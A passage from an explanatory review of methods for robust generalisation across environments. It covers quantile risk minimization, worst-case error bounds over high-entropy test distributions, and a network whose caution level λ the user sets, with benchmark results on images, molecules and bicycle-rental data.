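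The results fit the theory less well at lower levels. A model trained for the median should have the lowest median, but the models trained with α = 0.90 and 0.99 had lower ones. Quantile training also gave a lower average loss than ordinary training, even though ordinary training minimizes an average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to represent Q, or that the test cameras were harder than a random sample. The 99th percentile and the maximum depend on only one or two cameras.

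A second test, on predicting properties of molecules, had 43,793 test environments. Ordinary training had a slightly lower average loss than quantile training with α = 0.99 (0.051 against 0.053), but its largest loss was more than twice as high (16.04 against 7.16). Their 99th-percentile losses were similar (0.49 and 0.46). Environments had only 3.6 molecules on average, so some of the largest losses probably reflect individual difficult molecules more than difficult environments.

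In principle, the method gives a guarantee that an average cannot. With enough training environments and enough data from each, the estimated quantile is close to the true one for every model in the class, so α is roughly the probability that a new environment's error stays below the estimate. Eastwood and colleagues describe how one might use this in medicine, by training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen American hospitals and then deploying it in all American hospitals. They admit that truly independent environments are rare, since hospitals share funders and suppliers, and that a new hospital could fall outside the guarantee.

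### The worst sufficiently diverse distribution

The worst-case error of Loukas and colleagues, taken over test distributions whose entropy is within γ of the maximum, is a compromise of another kind, because it does not need a law Q. A classifier's error rate r on uniformly distributed inputs puts a limit on it. In simplified form, the worst error rate is at most the smaller of

(γ + log 2) / (−log r)  and  r + √(γ/2).

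Take a classifier that is wrong on 1% of uniform inputs, and again let γ = log 2, so that test inputs could be confined to half the space. The first expression gives 30%, and the second 60%. The true worst case is about 28%, so the 30% bound is fairly tight here. The worst distribution puts 28% of its probability on the 1% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and spreads the rest evenly over the other inputs.

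r is useful because it is an ordinary average under one known distribution, so one can estimate it from a sample and then apply the bound. A standard duality result gives the exact worst case, which is the smallest value, over all t > 0, of γ/t plus the soft maximum of the loss under the uniform distribution.

The guarantee weakens quickly when a model has many input variables. If each of 20 variables may be confined to half its range, γ is 20 · log 2. Loukas and colleagues' condition for a useful bound, r < e^(−γ), then requires fewer than one error in a million uniform inputs. The uniform distribution is also a poor fit for natural images, because nearly all uniformly random images look like noise. They suggest taking the domain to be the set of natural objects, but nobody can sample that set uniformly. In practice, they instead gave more weight to training examples from sparse regions,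 which helped when they could estimate the density of the data reasonably well.

### Leaving the choice to the user

All these measures require someone to choose a level of caution, usually before training. Singh and colleagues point out that the person training the model may be the wrong one to choose. An engineer may train a medical model on European hospital data without knowing where it will be used, while the doctor who uses it knows the patients and how serious a mistake would be.

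They therefore train one network that takes a number λ as an extra input, which the user sets after training. Setting λ = 0 corresponds to minimising the average error over the training environments, λ = 0.95 to minimising the mean over the worst 5%, and λ = 1 to minimising the maximum. They considered letting users weight each environment separately, but feared that people would find the weights hard to interpret and might favour the easy environments.

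At each training step, their algorithm tries several values of λ, computes the gradient for each, and finds the weighted combination of gradients with the smallest length. In theory, a small enough step along this combination improves the result for some values of λ without making it worse for any other. The network stops improving when any further gain at one value of λ would cause a loss at another.

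On the coloured digits, this network scored 95.8%, 69.5% and 70.3% in the three environments. At worst, it scored 30 points below the best possible classifier, compared with 72 points for average training and 46 for group DRO. The comparison favours this network because the user set λ to suit each environment, low for the first and high for the other two. A real user would need to know which kind of environment they were in to do the same. A simpler method that also takes λ as an input, but gives all values of λ equal weight in training, scored 96.0%, 63.1% and 68.3%. Most of the gain over average training therefore seems to come from having an adjustable λ.

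In another test, models predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using the four seasons of one year for training and those of the next for testing. Singh and colleagues compared each method, at each value of λ, with a model trained for that value alone. The largest shortfall was 4.81 for average training, 0.66 for worst-case training and 0.42 for the adjustable network. At high λ, the adjustable network did better than the models trained for those values. Singh and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained only on the worst seasons learns nothing from the others, while the adjustable network can also use what it learned at lower values of λ.

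They also object to the law Q itself. Following the statistician Peter Walley, they argue that putting a probability distribution on the possible test distributions amounts to assuming a single test distribution. This holds for the average-case error, by the mixture identity, but a quantile or the mean of the worst share can differ between two laws with the same mixture.

The two main limitations Singh and colleagues name are that training for a range of λ takes more computation than training for one value, and that users may struggle to express their caution as a number. Every setting of λ also gives some average over the training environments, so none protects against a hospital unlike any of them.
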